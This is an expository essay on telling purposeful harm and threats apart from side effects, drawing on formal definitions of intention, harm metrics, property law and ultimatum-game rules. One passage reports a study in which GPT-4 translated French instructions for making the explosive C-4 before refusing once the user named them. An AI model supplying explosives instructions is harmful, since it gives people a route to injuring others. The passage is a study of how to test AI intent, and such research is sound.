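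A builder who runs a road through someone's land out of spite harms the owner as an end. A builder who demands 30 to stay off the land uses the prospect of harm as a means of getting money. If the builder chooses the land only because it is the cheapest route, the owner's loss is a side effect.

The doctrine of double effect wouldn't excuse the cheapest route, though. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) lists formal conditions for the doctrine, including that total benefit must exceed total harm by more than some positive amount. The cheapest route saves the builder 10 and costs the owner 50, so it fails that condition whatever the builder intends. An owner deciding whether to refuse a demand needs only the part of the doctrine that concerns intention.

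### Can the builder intend only the road?

A builder who knocks down a house might say that he intended only to clear a path and foresaw that a family would lose its home. If we accept this, almost anyone can describe their aims narrowly enough to leave out the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some harms seem too close to what the agent intends to be called unintended.

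In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot describes a large man stuck in the mouth of a cave and a group of explorers trapped behind him with dynamite. The explorers could claim that they intend only to blow him into small pieces and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought this claim was ridiculous, but it is difficult to say exactly why.

Duff suggested asking whether the agent would have failed if the result had not happened. Suppose the crew in the cheapest-route case slid the house out of the way and the family lost nothing. The builder would still have a road for 100, so he wouldn't have failed. But if everyone could see that the threatening builder's road would leave the owner unharmed, nobody would pay him, and his plan would fail. So by Duff's test, only the threatening builder of the two needs the harm. But the test also implies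 that the explorers don't need the harm, since they would be delighted if the man survived the explosion.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner run into the same problem with the looping track. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations showing how each depends on the others. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, someone who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death, since the collision alone stops the trolley. If the model has only one variable for both, the same person intends his death. They think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man being hit and surviving, which oddly implies that a person with less imagination intends more harm.

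If we treat "the road takes the cheap route" and "the family loses its home" as a single outcome, even choosing the cheapest route becomes an intentional harm by the builder. We have good reason to separate them, because we can easily imagine one without the other. But the builder alone shouldn't decide how finely to divide up his actions.

Khaitovich and Özgün try to explain why intending one thing doesn't commit a person to intending another, even if she knows the two always go together. A citizen pays her taxes to avoid prosecution, knowing that the monarch always spends them on ceremonies. She intends to pay, but she may not intend to fund the ceremonies, because she has no control over how the monarch spends the money. They add that if a person controls both things and understands the connection, intending one should commit her to intending the other.

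That may count against the builder, because his own crew knocks down the house, while the citizen can point to a choice the monarch made. If this means the builder controls the loss, he intends it even when he only wants the cheapest route. He could reply that once he has chosen the route, he can't save the house, just as the citizen can't cancel a ceremony. The word "control" doesn't settle whether he is right.

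Some legal systems avoid the argument by counting nearly certain side effects as "indirectly" intended. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance can then be guilty of murder without wanting anyone to die. The rule is sensible in such cases, but it doesn't help identify threats, because the owner's loss is equally certain whether the builder goes through the land to save money or to punish a refusal.

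### Would another act do just as well?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that you intend an outcome if you wouldn't have acted as you did had your act made no difference to it. To make this precise, let U(a) be what an actor expects to get from act a, and let b be an alternative. Pick some outcomes O and imagine that they will turn out exactly as they would under a, whichever act the actor chooses. The actor intends to affect O if

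U(a) ≤ U(b, with O guaranteed)

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough to make b as good as a. Once the actor is sure of O, there is no longer any reason to prefer a. The second condition keeps out side effects, which we could otherwise add to O for free.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

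The following table applies the formula to two cases. In the first, the builder takes the cheapest route, which costs 100, when going around would cost 110. In the second, he uses the road as a threat. Building it would cost 120, going around would cost 110, and he demands 30 to go around. Suppose nine owners in ten pay him. His average result is then 0.9 × (−80) + 0.1 × (−120), or −84. If he instead asked for the money but went around regardless, the owners would know this, so nobody would pay and he would get −110.

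| Case | What we guarantee | Builder's actual plan | Going around, with the guarantee | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route | The owner loses the land | −100 | −110 | No |
| Cheapest route | The bill is 100 | −100 | −100 | Yes |
| Road as a threat | Owners who refuse lose the land | −84 | −110 | No |
| Road as a threat | Nine owners in ten pay 30 | −84 | −83 | Yes |
| Road as a threat | Any owner who refuses would lose the land, so nine in ten pay | −84 | −83 | Yes |

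For the cheapest route, the definition agrees with the utility test. The builder intends to save money, and the owner's loss is incidental.

In the threat case, the builder intends refusal to lead to a loss, but he doesn't intend the losses that actually happen, because they occur only when his plan goes wrong. If a landslide destroyed the land of everyone who had refused, he would be no closer to getting his 30. But if somebody else would reliably ruin the land of anyone who didn't pay him, he could collect the money and always take the cheaper detour.

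So the definition gives the same result as the utility test for the threat only if the model includes a variable for what *would* happen after a refusal. In a model with only the route, the payment and the loss, the ruined land would count as a side effect of fund-raising. For the same reason, we had to apply the utility test to the builder's whole policy.

The result also depends on when we apply the definition. After a refusal, the builder gets −120 by going through and −110 by going around. Going around is already better without any outcome being guaranteed, so the smallest sufficient set of outcomes is empty and he intends no outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of an intended *act* requires it to be at least as good as the alternatives, so he didn't build the road intentionally either. This is an absurd description of someone carrying out a threat, and to avoid it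 we have to consider the plan he adopted before the refusal.

The result changes if a neighbour will pay the builder 30 after seeing ruined land next door, and nothing otherwise. Going through now gives the builder −90 and going around gives −110, so he goes through. If the land were certain to be ruined anyway, going around would give him −80, and he would do that instead. He therefore intends the ruin as a means of frightening the neighbour.

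### Mixed motives and displaced owners

What someone intends can depend on which alternative we compare their act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. Likewise, a builder intends to produce a road if the alternative is to build nothing, but he intends only to save 10 if the alternative is the detour. To find out whether he is threatening the owner, we should compare his plan with one that spares the owner, as in the response test.

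A builder with more than one reason for his route can intend a harm that the utility test counts as incidental. Suppose the land route costs 100 and the detour 110, and the builder also gets a pleasure worth 1 from the owner's distress. Going through the land gives him −99. The detour would give him −100 if we guaranteed the lower bill, −109 if we guaranteed the distress, and −99 only if we guaranteed both, so he intends both the lower bill and the distress. The harm is still incidental by the utility test, as it was for the earlier builder whose spite made no difference to the route.

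Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner designed their definition to cover cases like this. In their example, Louis plants a bomb that will kill two people, and he would have planted it to kill either one. A rule that considered each death separately would imply that he intended neither. Counting both deaths as intended is clearly right for Louis. The definition is less appealing for the builder, because it makes the owner's distress intentional however slight the builder's amusement is. In this case, the utility test gives a more useful answer to an owner deciding whether to refuse.

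The builder with an empty flat is an example of disagreement in the other direction. After paying 120 for the land route and collecting 25 in rent, he gets −95. If the owner were certain to rent the flat anyway, the builder would do better to take the detour, which would give him −85, so he intends to make the owner move. This answer fits ordinary English, and the utility test could not give it. But he intends only the move, so the problem of closeness arises again, because it is unclear whether intending the move includes intending the owner's loss of 50.

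Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which says that the particular result an agent intends is the best one it considers possible. They imagine an algorithm that shows users addictive videos to keep them watching. Its best result comes when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't influence. On the earlier account, the algorithm intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead require the agent's decision to cause the outcome in the particular circumstances. So if an owner was already going to give the builder 30 as a present, the builder has not intentionally made the owner pay.

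### An answer for source code

These definitions still require us to know what the actor wants and believes. Ward and colleagues offer a version that doesn't. We observe what a system does, then guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. If it does, it intended that outcome. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition when the system always chooses optimally, whatever we change about its situation, and departs from its usual policy only when another is strictly better.

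A reasonable reply to the objection that code just does things is that we can test for a purpose without finding one written in the code. We can run the builder's program again in a world where the owner's land is already ruined. If the program still goes ahead, ruining the land wasn't its purpose. In the utility test, we leave the land unchanged and instead edit the program's beliefs about the owner's preferences.

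Ward and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but continued when the user said "apple" instead. By their definition, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Another trial shows how this can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named them, or that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, guaranteeing the outcome also changed something else that affected GPT-4's choice.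 Similarly, telling the builder's program that the land is already ruined might also suggest that it is now cheaper to build on.

For some programs, it is more useful to ask why someone wrote them that way. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to designers, so that an outcome is intentional if it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. A program that simply sends demands and publishes secrets may have no aims of its own, but its author probably does. For the same reason, we had to consider the aims of the hired sadist's employer.

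### What a definition of harm leaves out

It might seem simpler to define harm carefully and refuse anyone who threatens to cause it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken some default action. The harm is the average of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U is the utility function of the person affected. Taking the maximum prevents benefits in some circumstances from cancelling out harms in others.

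Their motivating example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both treatments have an 80 percent survival rate, but half of the patients the second kills, or one in ten of all those treated, would have lived without it. The first treatment kills no one, so their definition gives it a harm of 0 and the second a harm of 0.1.

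Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than the default. They expect people to disagree about the default, for example in cases of euthanasia, and consider it an advantage that their definition makes clear exactly what the disagreement is about.

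The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose an owner wins 80 in a lottery and loses 50 to a road the next day. If the default action is to go around, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of 50. If the default utility is the owner's position before the lottery, the owner is still 30 above it, so there is no harm in Beckers and colleagues' sense. We could choose a higher default, but their definition doesn't require it.

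Neither approach distinguishes a road built along the cheapest route from a road used as a threat. If the default is the detour, a road through the land causes the owner a harm of 50 in both cases. If the default is a utility of 0, the builder's choice leaves the owner below it in both cases. These definitions use the owner's preferences and the effects of the road, but not the builder's reasons. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can harm someone without knowing anything about that person's preferences.

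We could get different results by making the land route the default for the builder who is saving money and the detour the default for the one making a threat. But we would then be choosing the defaults according to the builders' purposes, which we wanted to use the definition to determine.

Richens and colleagues discuss two similar cases. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to prevent a better thief from stealing $2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal model, but most people think Alice harms Bob in the first and not in the second. To get this result, Richens and colleagues ignore the prevented theft when they calculate the harm of the robbery, but count the prevented torture when they calculate the harm of the shooting. They justify counting the torture on the grounds that Alice fired in order to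 prevent it. They therefore need to know Alice's purpose before they can choose a calculation, so they can't use the calculation to work out her purpose.

Adding blame doesn't help much either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much more likely an act made the bad outcome, and reduce it if the alternative would have cost the agent more. The reduction is the extra cost divided by a number N, which must be larger than any cost involved. If N is 200, the builder who saves 10 by crossing the land has a degree of blame of 0.95 for the owner's loss, while the builder who pays extra to carry out a threat has a degree of 1. An agent can deserve blame for a side effect, but a difference of 0.05 does little to distinguish a threat from a bill.

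### The chairman and the environment

If formal definitions are sensitive to the choice of variables, perhaps we should rely on ordinary people to recognise harm done on purpose. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) tested how people make this judgement. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories.

In one story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care at all about that either.

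Eighty-two percent of the people who read that the chairman harmed the environment said he did so intentionally, but only 23 percent of those who read that he helped it said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with a story about a lieutenant who orders his troops to take a hill, knowing that this will move some of them into the line of fire in one version and out of it in the other.

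The chairman's reasons are identical in both stories. If we guaranteed the effect on the environment, he would still want the programme for its profits, so by Ward and colleagues' definition he doesn't intend to harm or help the environment. The people in the park seem to have judged the effect first and let that judgment influence whether they called the effect intentional. By that standard, the builder who takes the cheapest route probably destroys the house intentionally too, at least if he says he doesn't care about the family.

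*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) proposes that people treat suffering as evidence that somebody meant to cause it. Asking them to imagine that nobody meant to has little effect, because the suffering that led them to infer the intention is still there. When the environment benefits, there is no suffering to explain. This is one of several theories of the result, and it would also explain why victims of an expensive accident so readily suspect malice.

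The experiment doesn't show that the formal definitions are wrong, because Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally*, and Anscombe's distinction allows someone to cause harm intentionally without harm being their purpose. But it does give anyone who plans to refuse threats on instinct a reason to be careful. Two people who disagree about whether a motorway is a good idea may also disagree about whether its builder is trying to harm them, even if they agree about all his costs.

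### Spite, leverage and the water of Bradford

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States usually don't consider an owner's purpose in using his land. Mitchell Berman (2014), in *Abuse of Property Right Without Political Foundations*, gives the example of Oliver, who puts up a large sculpture on his own land to block his neighbour Teresa's light. If the sculpture complies with the planning rules, Oliver may build it, whatever his reason.

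The legal scholar Larissa Katz disputes this position in *Spite and Extortion*, the article Berman was replying to. She argues that owners abuse their rights if they make an otherwise permitted decision solely to harm others. The harm may be an end in itself, which she calls spite, or a means of getting others to do what the owner wants, which she calls leverage. She approves of a court ruling that stopped a man from making noise on his own property to pressure the couple next door into giving up their music.

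Katz derives this principle from a theory of what ownership is for. People disagree about how to use things, so society gives each owner the authority to decide which uses are worthwhile. Owners who are only trying to hurt somebody aren't making that kind of decision, so they exceed their authority.

Berman thinks Katz is broadly right about abuse but wrong about the reason for it. Her theory would condemn far too much. Suppose Oswald is about to paint his house yellow when a neighbour he hates says how nice that would look, so Oswald paints it green. He has only withheld a small pleasure from the neighbour, not harmed him, even though he didn't consider which colour was worthwhile. Or suppose Oscar locks a vase in a cupboard because a drunken friend dares him to. This harms nobody, and Oscar surely has the right to do it, even though he doesn't think it is a worthwhile use of a vase.

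Berman would base the principle on the general moral rule against harming people, which also applies outside property law. This lets him explain why it can be a crime to demand money for keeping a secret that you seemed free to reveal. He thinks your right to reveal it was always limited. You exceed that right by revealing something that you expect to damage a person's reputation if you don't believe the disclosure is justified. Offering to keep quiet for money is evidence that you don't believe it is justified. On this view, Katz's cases of leverage are blackmail, with a fence or a noise in place of a secret.

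He finds the same structure in constitutional law. A government may decline to provide free school lunches, but it may not withhold them to make a constitutional right more burdensome to exercise. The difference is whether the government acts *because of* that burden or *despite* it. This is very close to the distinction between purposeful and incidental harm.

Berman's inference from an offer to a motive is weaker for roads than for secrets, because the builder who threatens and the builder who sells a detour make the same demand. Berman accepts that the inference depends heavily on the circumstances.

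The best-known English case on the question is *Bradford v Pickles* (1895). The city of Bradford got part of its water from springs fed by water that seeped through Edward Pickles's land. Pickles began digging in a way that would divert the water. He said he wanted to drain the land to extract stone. The city claimed that he had no real interest in the stone and was trying to make it buy him out, and it asked the courts to stop him.

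The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for Pickles. It held that a landowner was entitled to take water that seeped under his land in no definite channel, and that a bad motive could not make a lawful act unlawful. The judges therefore didn't need to decide whether the city was right about his motive. Lord Macnaghten saw no reason why Pickles should store the city's water without payment.

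If the city was right, Pickles was using leverage in Katz's sense, and his digging was a threat by both the utility test and the response test. Suppose the tunnel cost 10 and the stone was worth nothing. Then he would not have dug if the city hadn't minded losing the water, or if he had known the city would never pay. If the stone was worth 15, he would have dug in either case, and he could fairly have asked the city for compensation to stop.

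The case is harder if the stone was worth something, but less than it cost to dig out. If it was worth 4, Pickles would still have lost 6 by digging without a payment, so both tests would still identify a threat. But he would have had some interest in the stone, and a court that took Katz's word "solely" literally would have had to let him continue. An owner with a purely strategic plan could then satisfy the court by selling a few cartloads of stone.

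The Lords' rule avoids inquiries of this kind and lets people use their land without defending their motives to a judge. It also leaves the target to deal with any extortion. Bradford could still refuse to pay. If other landowners uphill could also divert its water, it had good reason to refuse, because paying Pickles would have shown them how much they could earn by digging.

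## Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

Bradford would have been resisting pressure by refusing to pay Pickles. A refusal can also apply pressure, as in the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the units that way. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything, and there is no second round.

The reference page *ultimatum game* compares this to selling a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of value. A buyer who won't pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of that value.

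A responder who follows causal decision theory accepts an offer of 1 unit out of 10, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. A proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9. The responder could do better with a policy of rejecting low offers, if the proposer knew about it. But rejecting an offer hurts both players, so the policy looks a lot like a threat.

### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky suggested that the responder should accept any offer it considers fair, and reject other offers just often enough to make them less profitable for the proposer than a fair one. Suppose the responder considers 5 each fair, but the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, say 83 percent. The proposer then expects 0.83 × 6 = 4.98, slightly less than the 5 it would get from an even split. The responder expects 0.83 × 4 = 3.32.

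In general, if the proposer keeps *k* > 5 units, the responder accepts with a probability a little below 5/*k*. The gap between that probability and 5/*k* grows with *k*, so the proposer does worse on average the more it tries to keep. The table compares probabilities that fit this rule with the acceptance rates that *ultimatum game* gives for human players.

| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer expects | Acceptance by people | Proposer expects |
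|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 4.98 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 7 | 3 | 70% | 4.90 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 8 | 2 | 60% | 4.80 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 9 | 1 | 53% | 4.77 | 20% | 1.80 |

If the responder rejected every offer below 5, a proposer who honestly thought 4.99 was fair would leave them both with nothing. Under the rule, this disagreement would lead to a rejection only about once in 500 games. Accepting every offer would avoid those rejections too, but it would encourage low offers.

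People punish low offers much more severely than the rule requires. One possible reason is that some responders accept low offers too often. If most responders accepted an offer of 3 with 70 percent probability, the proposer would expect 4.90 from them, slightly less than the 5 from offering 5. But if more than one in 14 responders accepted it with 90 percent probability, offering 3 to everybody would pay better than offering 5. The other responders would then have to reject it more often to keep it unprofitable.

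Yudkowsky had proposed an earlier version in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In a comment on that post, Armstrong suggested a version without the extra penalty, which in this game would be like accepting with a probability of exactly 5/6. The proposer would then expect 5 whether it offered 4 or 5. A commenter pointed out that a proposer who expects the same either way might choose the lower offer out of spite, but also said adding the penalty "seems to be pure blackmail". The commenter would still have given in to it, because they lost nothing by complying.

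### Applying the tests

The standard definition from Straffin's textbook supports the commenter's description. Rejecting an offer of 4 costs the responder 4 and the proposer 6, and the responder plans to do it only to discourage such offers. A participant in the *Planecrash* discussion observed that, under this definition, any condition a responder sets is a threat. So is any condition for walking away from a trade that would benefit both sides. By the same definition, a shopper who would pay 100 for a coat but says she will leave if it costs more than 60 is threatening the shopkeeper.

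The response test gives the same result. If the proposer responds to the rule, the responder gets 5 by following it. If the proposer will offer 4 regardless, the responder gets 4 by always accepting and expects 3.32 by following the rule. The payoffs in the formula are therefore 5, 4 and 3.32, which satisfy both inequalities.

If the responder's rule is a threat, a proposer who has resolved to ignore all threats has to disregard it and make the same offer it would have made to someone who always accepts. It would propose to keep 9 and expect to get 4.77 instead of 5. Against the people in the table, it would expect 1.80 instead of 4.80.

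Some responders may reject low offers because they can't stand them. If accepting 2 would leave a responder feeling 3 units worse, she would rather have nothing, even if she could not influence the proposer's offer. Her refusal is then a warning by the response test. *Credible Threats* (2025) uses a branch of game theory in which payoffs can depend on players' beliefs as well as on what happens, so it can include a responder who is angry because she expected more.

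Experiments don't fully separate anger from deterrence. People are far more likely to accept $2 out of $10 when they know the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more. A simple dislike of unequal results can't explain this. Either a policy of deterring greed or resentment at a deliberate insult could, since the proposer had no choice. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012) found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and behaving generously or cooperatively in several other games, so rejection is poor evidence of a general concern for fairness.

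A responder might also acquire the anger on purpose. One participant in the *Planecrash* discussion imagined saying, in effect, "I've already altered my brain so that giving in would hurt, and I'm only informing you." As with the Schelling house buyer's bet, this is a threat if we start the response test before the alteration.

The utility test is harder to apply. In the LessWrong thread about purposeful harm, someone pointed out that the only reason to reject an unfair split is to penalise the proposer, which seems to fit the definition exactly. The commenter who proposed the definition couldn't say whether it applied, because it is hard to imagine an unfair split of something the proposer doesn't value.

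The most natural solution is to keep the offer of 4 and imagine that the proposer doesn't mind losing the other 6. Rejection could not discourage such a proposer, so the responder would accept. The real proposer would get 6 if the responder accepted, but expects only 4.98 under the rule. The harm is therefore purposeful. It is also a threat, because the responder would not harm a proposer who offered 5.

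But someone who didn't value the units might have made a different offer. If they would have given the responder all 10, the real proposer would get 0 from that split. Since 4.98 is no worse than 0, there is no longer any purposeful harm under the formula. An indifferent proposer has no reason to prefer one split to another, so it could just as easily have offered nothing. The commenter's difficulty is real, and we avoid it only by deciding in advance to hold the offer fixed.

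The expectation test has a similar problem. Here the proposer is the target, and "paying" means raising its offer to 5. A proposer known for doing this gets 5. The result for a proposer known never to offer more than 4 depends on how responders treat it:

| What a responder does about a proposer who won't go above 4 | Proposer expects | Verdict on the demand for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up and accepts 4 | 6 | Extortion |
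| Keeps following the rule | 4.98 | Trade |
| Refuses to play with that proposer | 0 | Trade |

So the demand counts as extortion if the responder would back down, and as trade if not. Knowing which it is helps a proposer decide what to offer. But it is a strange basis for calling a demand legitimate, because a robber who shoots even the people he knows will refuse would also count as a trader.

### Three ways to exempt the refusal

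Yudkowsky doesn't regard the responder's rule as the kind of threat that rational agents should ignore. In *Planecrash*, "threat" is a rough translation of a technical term from an invented world, and characters who refuse to give in to threats also reject unfair splits. Readers have tried to define "threat" in a way that allows both.

One participant guessed that the definition refers to fairness, so that a policy is a threat only if it aims to leave the target with less than a fair share. The responder's rule aims at 5 each, so it would not be a threat. The mayor's threatener aims to leave the mayor at −10 when it would be fair to leave the mayor alone, so fairness doesn't exempt the threatener.

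*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* takes a similar approach to negotiation. It assumes that we have a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. A rational agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other agent also gets less than its fair share. In the post's example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The first agent considers 12 each fair, but the second honestly believes that 11 for the first and 13 for itself would be fairer. The first agent shouldn't accept this, because others would then have a reason to adopt the same belief. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second has gained nothing by disagreeing and both still do better than 8.

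If a responder sincerely believes that it deserves 9 of the 10 units, it sees rejecting an offer of 5 as a defence against exploitation, but by the proposer's standard the rejection is an attempt to take 4 units that belong to the proposer. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the 2013 proposal by giving each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. This describes the players well, but it means that the same refusal is a threat relative to one fair set and not the other.

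We can't dismiss this responder as confused. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* finds different attitudes to fairness in two groups who played the game. Kenyan farmers were especially unwilling to accept low offers, and almost half rejected an offer of 30 percent of the total. A 9 to 1 split may even be right if the responder did nine-tenths of the work. In *Planecrash*, the children who learn the rule also play a version in which the two players earn their sweets by solving a puzzle together, and sometimes one has the harder job.

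Another LessWrong writer tried to extend Yudkowsky's rule to all two-player games. The writer granted that the responder's refusal is a threat in the ordinary sense, and asked when ideal agents should make or resist such threats. The writer suggested treating the other agent's policy as an offer and imagining the response that serves you best. If that response would lead to a socially optimal result, you should accept the offer. Otherwise, you should sometimes refuse, to encourage better offers. The proposer's best response to Yudkowsky's rule is to offer 5, which divides all 10 units evenly, so by this test the proposer should accept the rule.

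Whether it exempts the responder who wants 9 depends on what "socially optimal" means. If the term means the largest total payoff, a policy of rejecting everything below 9 qualifies, because the proposer's best reply is to offer 9 and nothing is wasted. The mayor's threatener also qualifies, because paying leaves the mayor at −10 and the threatener at 20, a total of 10, compared with 0 if the threatener had stayed at home.

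Requiring the largest total does rule out some greedy policies. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that restates Yudkowsky's rule, asked why a responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of its share. The proposer's best reply is to offer two-thirds, which the responder accepts only four times in nine. The proposer expects about 1.5 and the responder about 3, so more than half of the 10 units are wasted on average. This policy therefore fails the test. A flat demand for 9 is also greedy, but it passes because the proposer does best by meeting it, and nothing is wasted.

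We can exclude the flat demand by requiring a socially optimal result to be reasonably equal, but that relies on fairness again, as the LessWrong writer acknowledges. Agents are supposed to use their own theory of social choice, and some might define fairness by bargaining power, so that a powerless agent's fair share is nothing.

A participant in the *Planecrash* discussion proposed not counting a policy as a threat if it still allows the best coordinated outcome. On this view, a threat is an attempt to get more than well-coordinated rational agents could get, by ensuring that others get less. Insisting on half is allowed because the players can still get 5 each, which the participant took to be the best they could do on average. A responder who insists on 9 is making a threat because this rules out that outcome.

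Players can also average 5 each without splitting evenly. Suppose a coin toss decides who will be the responder, and the responder always gets 9. Each player then has an equal chance of 9 or 1, which averages 5. If each extra unit is worth the same to a player however many they already have, this is as good for both as always splitting evenly. A responder could therefore insist on 9 and still leave both players able to get the best average, provided that it would accept 1 as proposer. The exemption does exclude a player who claims 9 in either position, but only because we have assumed that the players should be interchangeable, which a responder who did most of the work would dispute.

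The participant also thought insisting on exactly half was a borderline case, because a tiny change in the game could turn it into a threat. If the proposer had spent 0.02 on setting up the game, an even division of what remained would give the responder 4.99. A responder who still insisted on 5 would be blocking the best outcome. Rejecting low offers with a probability that depends on their size is less sensitive to such changes.

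### Meeting someone who demands nine

The proposer can use a counterpart of Yudkowsky's rule without deciding whether a responder is threatening or sincere. If the responder accepts nothing below 9, the proposer can offer 9 with a probability just under 5/9 and otherwise make an offer that the responder will reject. At 55 percent, the responder expects 4.95, slightly less than it would have got by accepting 5, and the proposer expects only 0.55.

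Both players do badly if the responder sincerely believes that it deserves 9 of the 10 units and applies the rule using that belief. It accepts an even split with a probability just under 1/5, so that the proposer expects slightly less than the 1 unit the responder thinks it deserves. The responder also expects slightly less than 1. If the proposer believes that it deserves 9 too, it offers 1, and the responder accepts with a probability just under 1/9. Together they then expect about 1.1 of the 10 units.

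In the discussion of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, someone asked about a rock with "$9" painted on it, which would do better than rational agents if they always gave it $9. The reply was that an agent who gives in only some of the time keeps the rock's average below $5. But *ultimatum game* warns against treating everything like the rock. If a field yields less grain than you think fair, you should still harvest it, because refusing won't increase the yield. But you should resist a robot that rejects every offer below $9 if someone probably designed it to exploit people like you.

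A sincere believer doesn't fit either description. They didn't adopt the belief as a tactic, so refusing them may achieve nothing immediately. But a proposer who always gave in to sincere believers would give other people a reason to come to hold such beliefs sincerely.

### "I will ignore all threats"

The participant who asked whether this announcement was itself a threat pointed out that it commits an agent to act against its own interests to make others behave better. For this reason, the Countess's refusal to pay the Baron and the responder's rule both count as threats under the response test.

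The utility test gives the same result if we hold the Baron's demand fixed. If he didn't care about money but would still expose her unless she paid, refusing could not discourage him, so she would pay. She refuses the real Baron because he wants the money. If we let his demand change, he never asks for money, and she has nothing to refuse.

The similarity also makes her announcement vulnerable, because a blackmailer can commit to ignoring everyone's commitment to ignore threats. Neither announcement looks more legitimate. If both keep their word, the blackmailer carries out the threat and both suffer.

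The Countess's refusal is arguably not a threat, because it leaves the Baron no worse off than if they had never met, unless he chooses to expose the affair. The participant who favoured the best coordinated outcome did not count her policy as a threat for a similar reason, since both of them can still have that outcome. This case also leaves much less to argue about than the ultimatum game, because the Countess only wants to keep what she has and doesn't need to decide how much she deserves.

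That participant still considered ignoring *all* threats too rigid, and preferred to refuse often enough to make threats unprofitable on average. The Countess could pay nine times in ten and still deter a Baron who knew it, because he would expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. (The same approach works in games of chicken.) Under either policy, she must first know which demands are threats. If a proposer counts refusals of unfair offers as threats and follows the rule "ignore all threats", it will keep making unfair offers.

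### Could a definition do without fairness?

A promising way to avoid judging fairness at all is to compare the result with what would have happened if the two sides had never met. Yudkowsky has distinguished negotiation from extortion in much this way. Each side in a negotiation would rather meet than not, because it might profit, while the victim of extortion would rather the whole thing had never happened.

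In his example, you are selling a work of art to someone who values their own life at $1 billion and would gain $1 million from the trade. You could refuse the trade with 10 percent probability or shoot them with 0.01 percent probability. Either policy costs them $100,000 on average, but only shooting them can leave them worse off than if you didn't exist.

This comparison also explains why the payoffs in the ultimatum game aren't enough to identify a threat. A reader imagined a merchant with a cartload of silk and a robber who will burn it unless he gets a share. If the silk is worth 10 and burning it leaves both with nothing, they are playing the ultimatum game. But the robber is making a threat and the responder isn't, because the merchant would have had all 10 without the robber, while a proposer would have had nothing without a responder.

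| Way of exempting a refusal | Responder who wants 5 | Responder who sincerely wants 9 | Mayor's threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| It aims at a fair division | Exempt | Exempt by its own standard only | Threat |
| The best reply gives the largest total | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| It leaves the best coordinated outcome within reach, taken to be 5 each or no demand | Exempt | Threat | Threat |
| It leaves the target no worse off than never having met | Exempt | Exempt | Threat |

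The last row correctly separates both responders from the blackmailer without mentioning fairness, but it can't separate the responders from each other. Both are prepared to lose an offer to get a better one, and neither can leave the proposer below 0. They differ only in how much they demand. A definition that permits one and condemns the other needs a reason to draw the line between 5 and 9.

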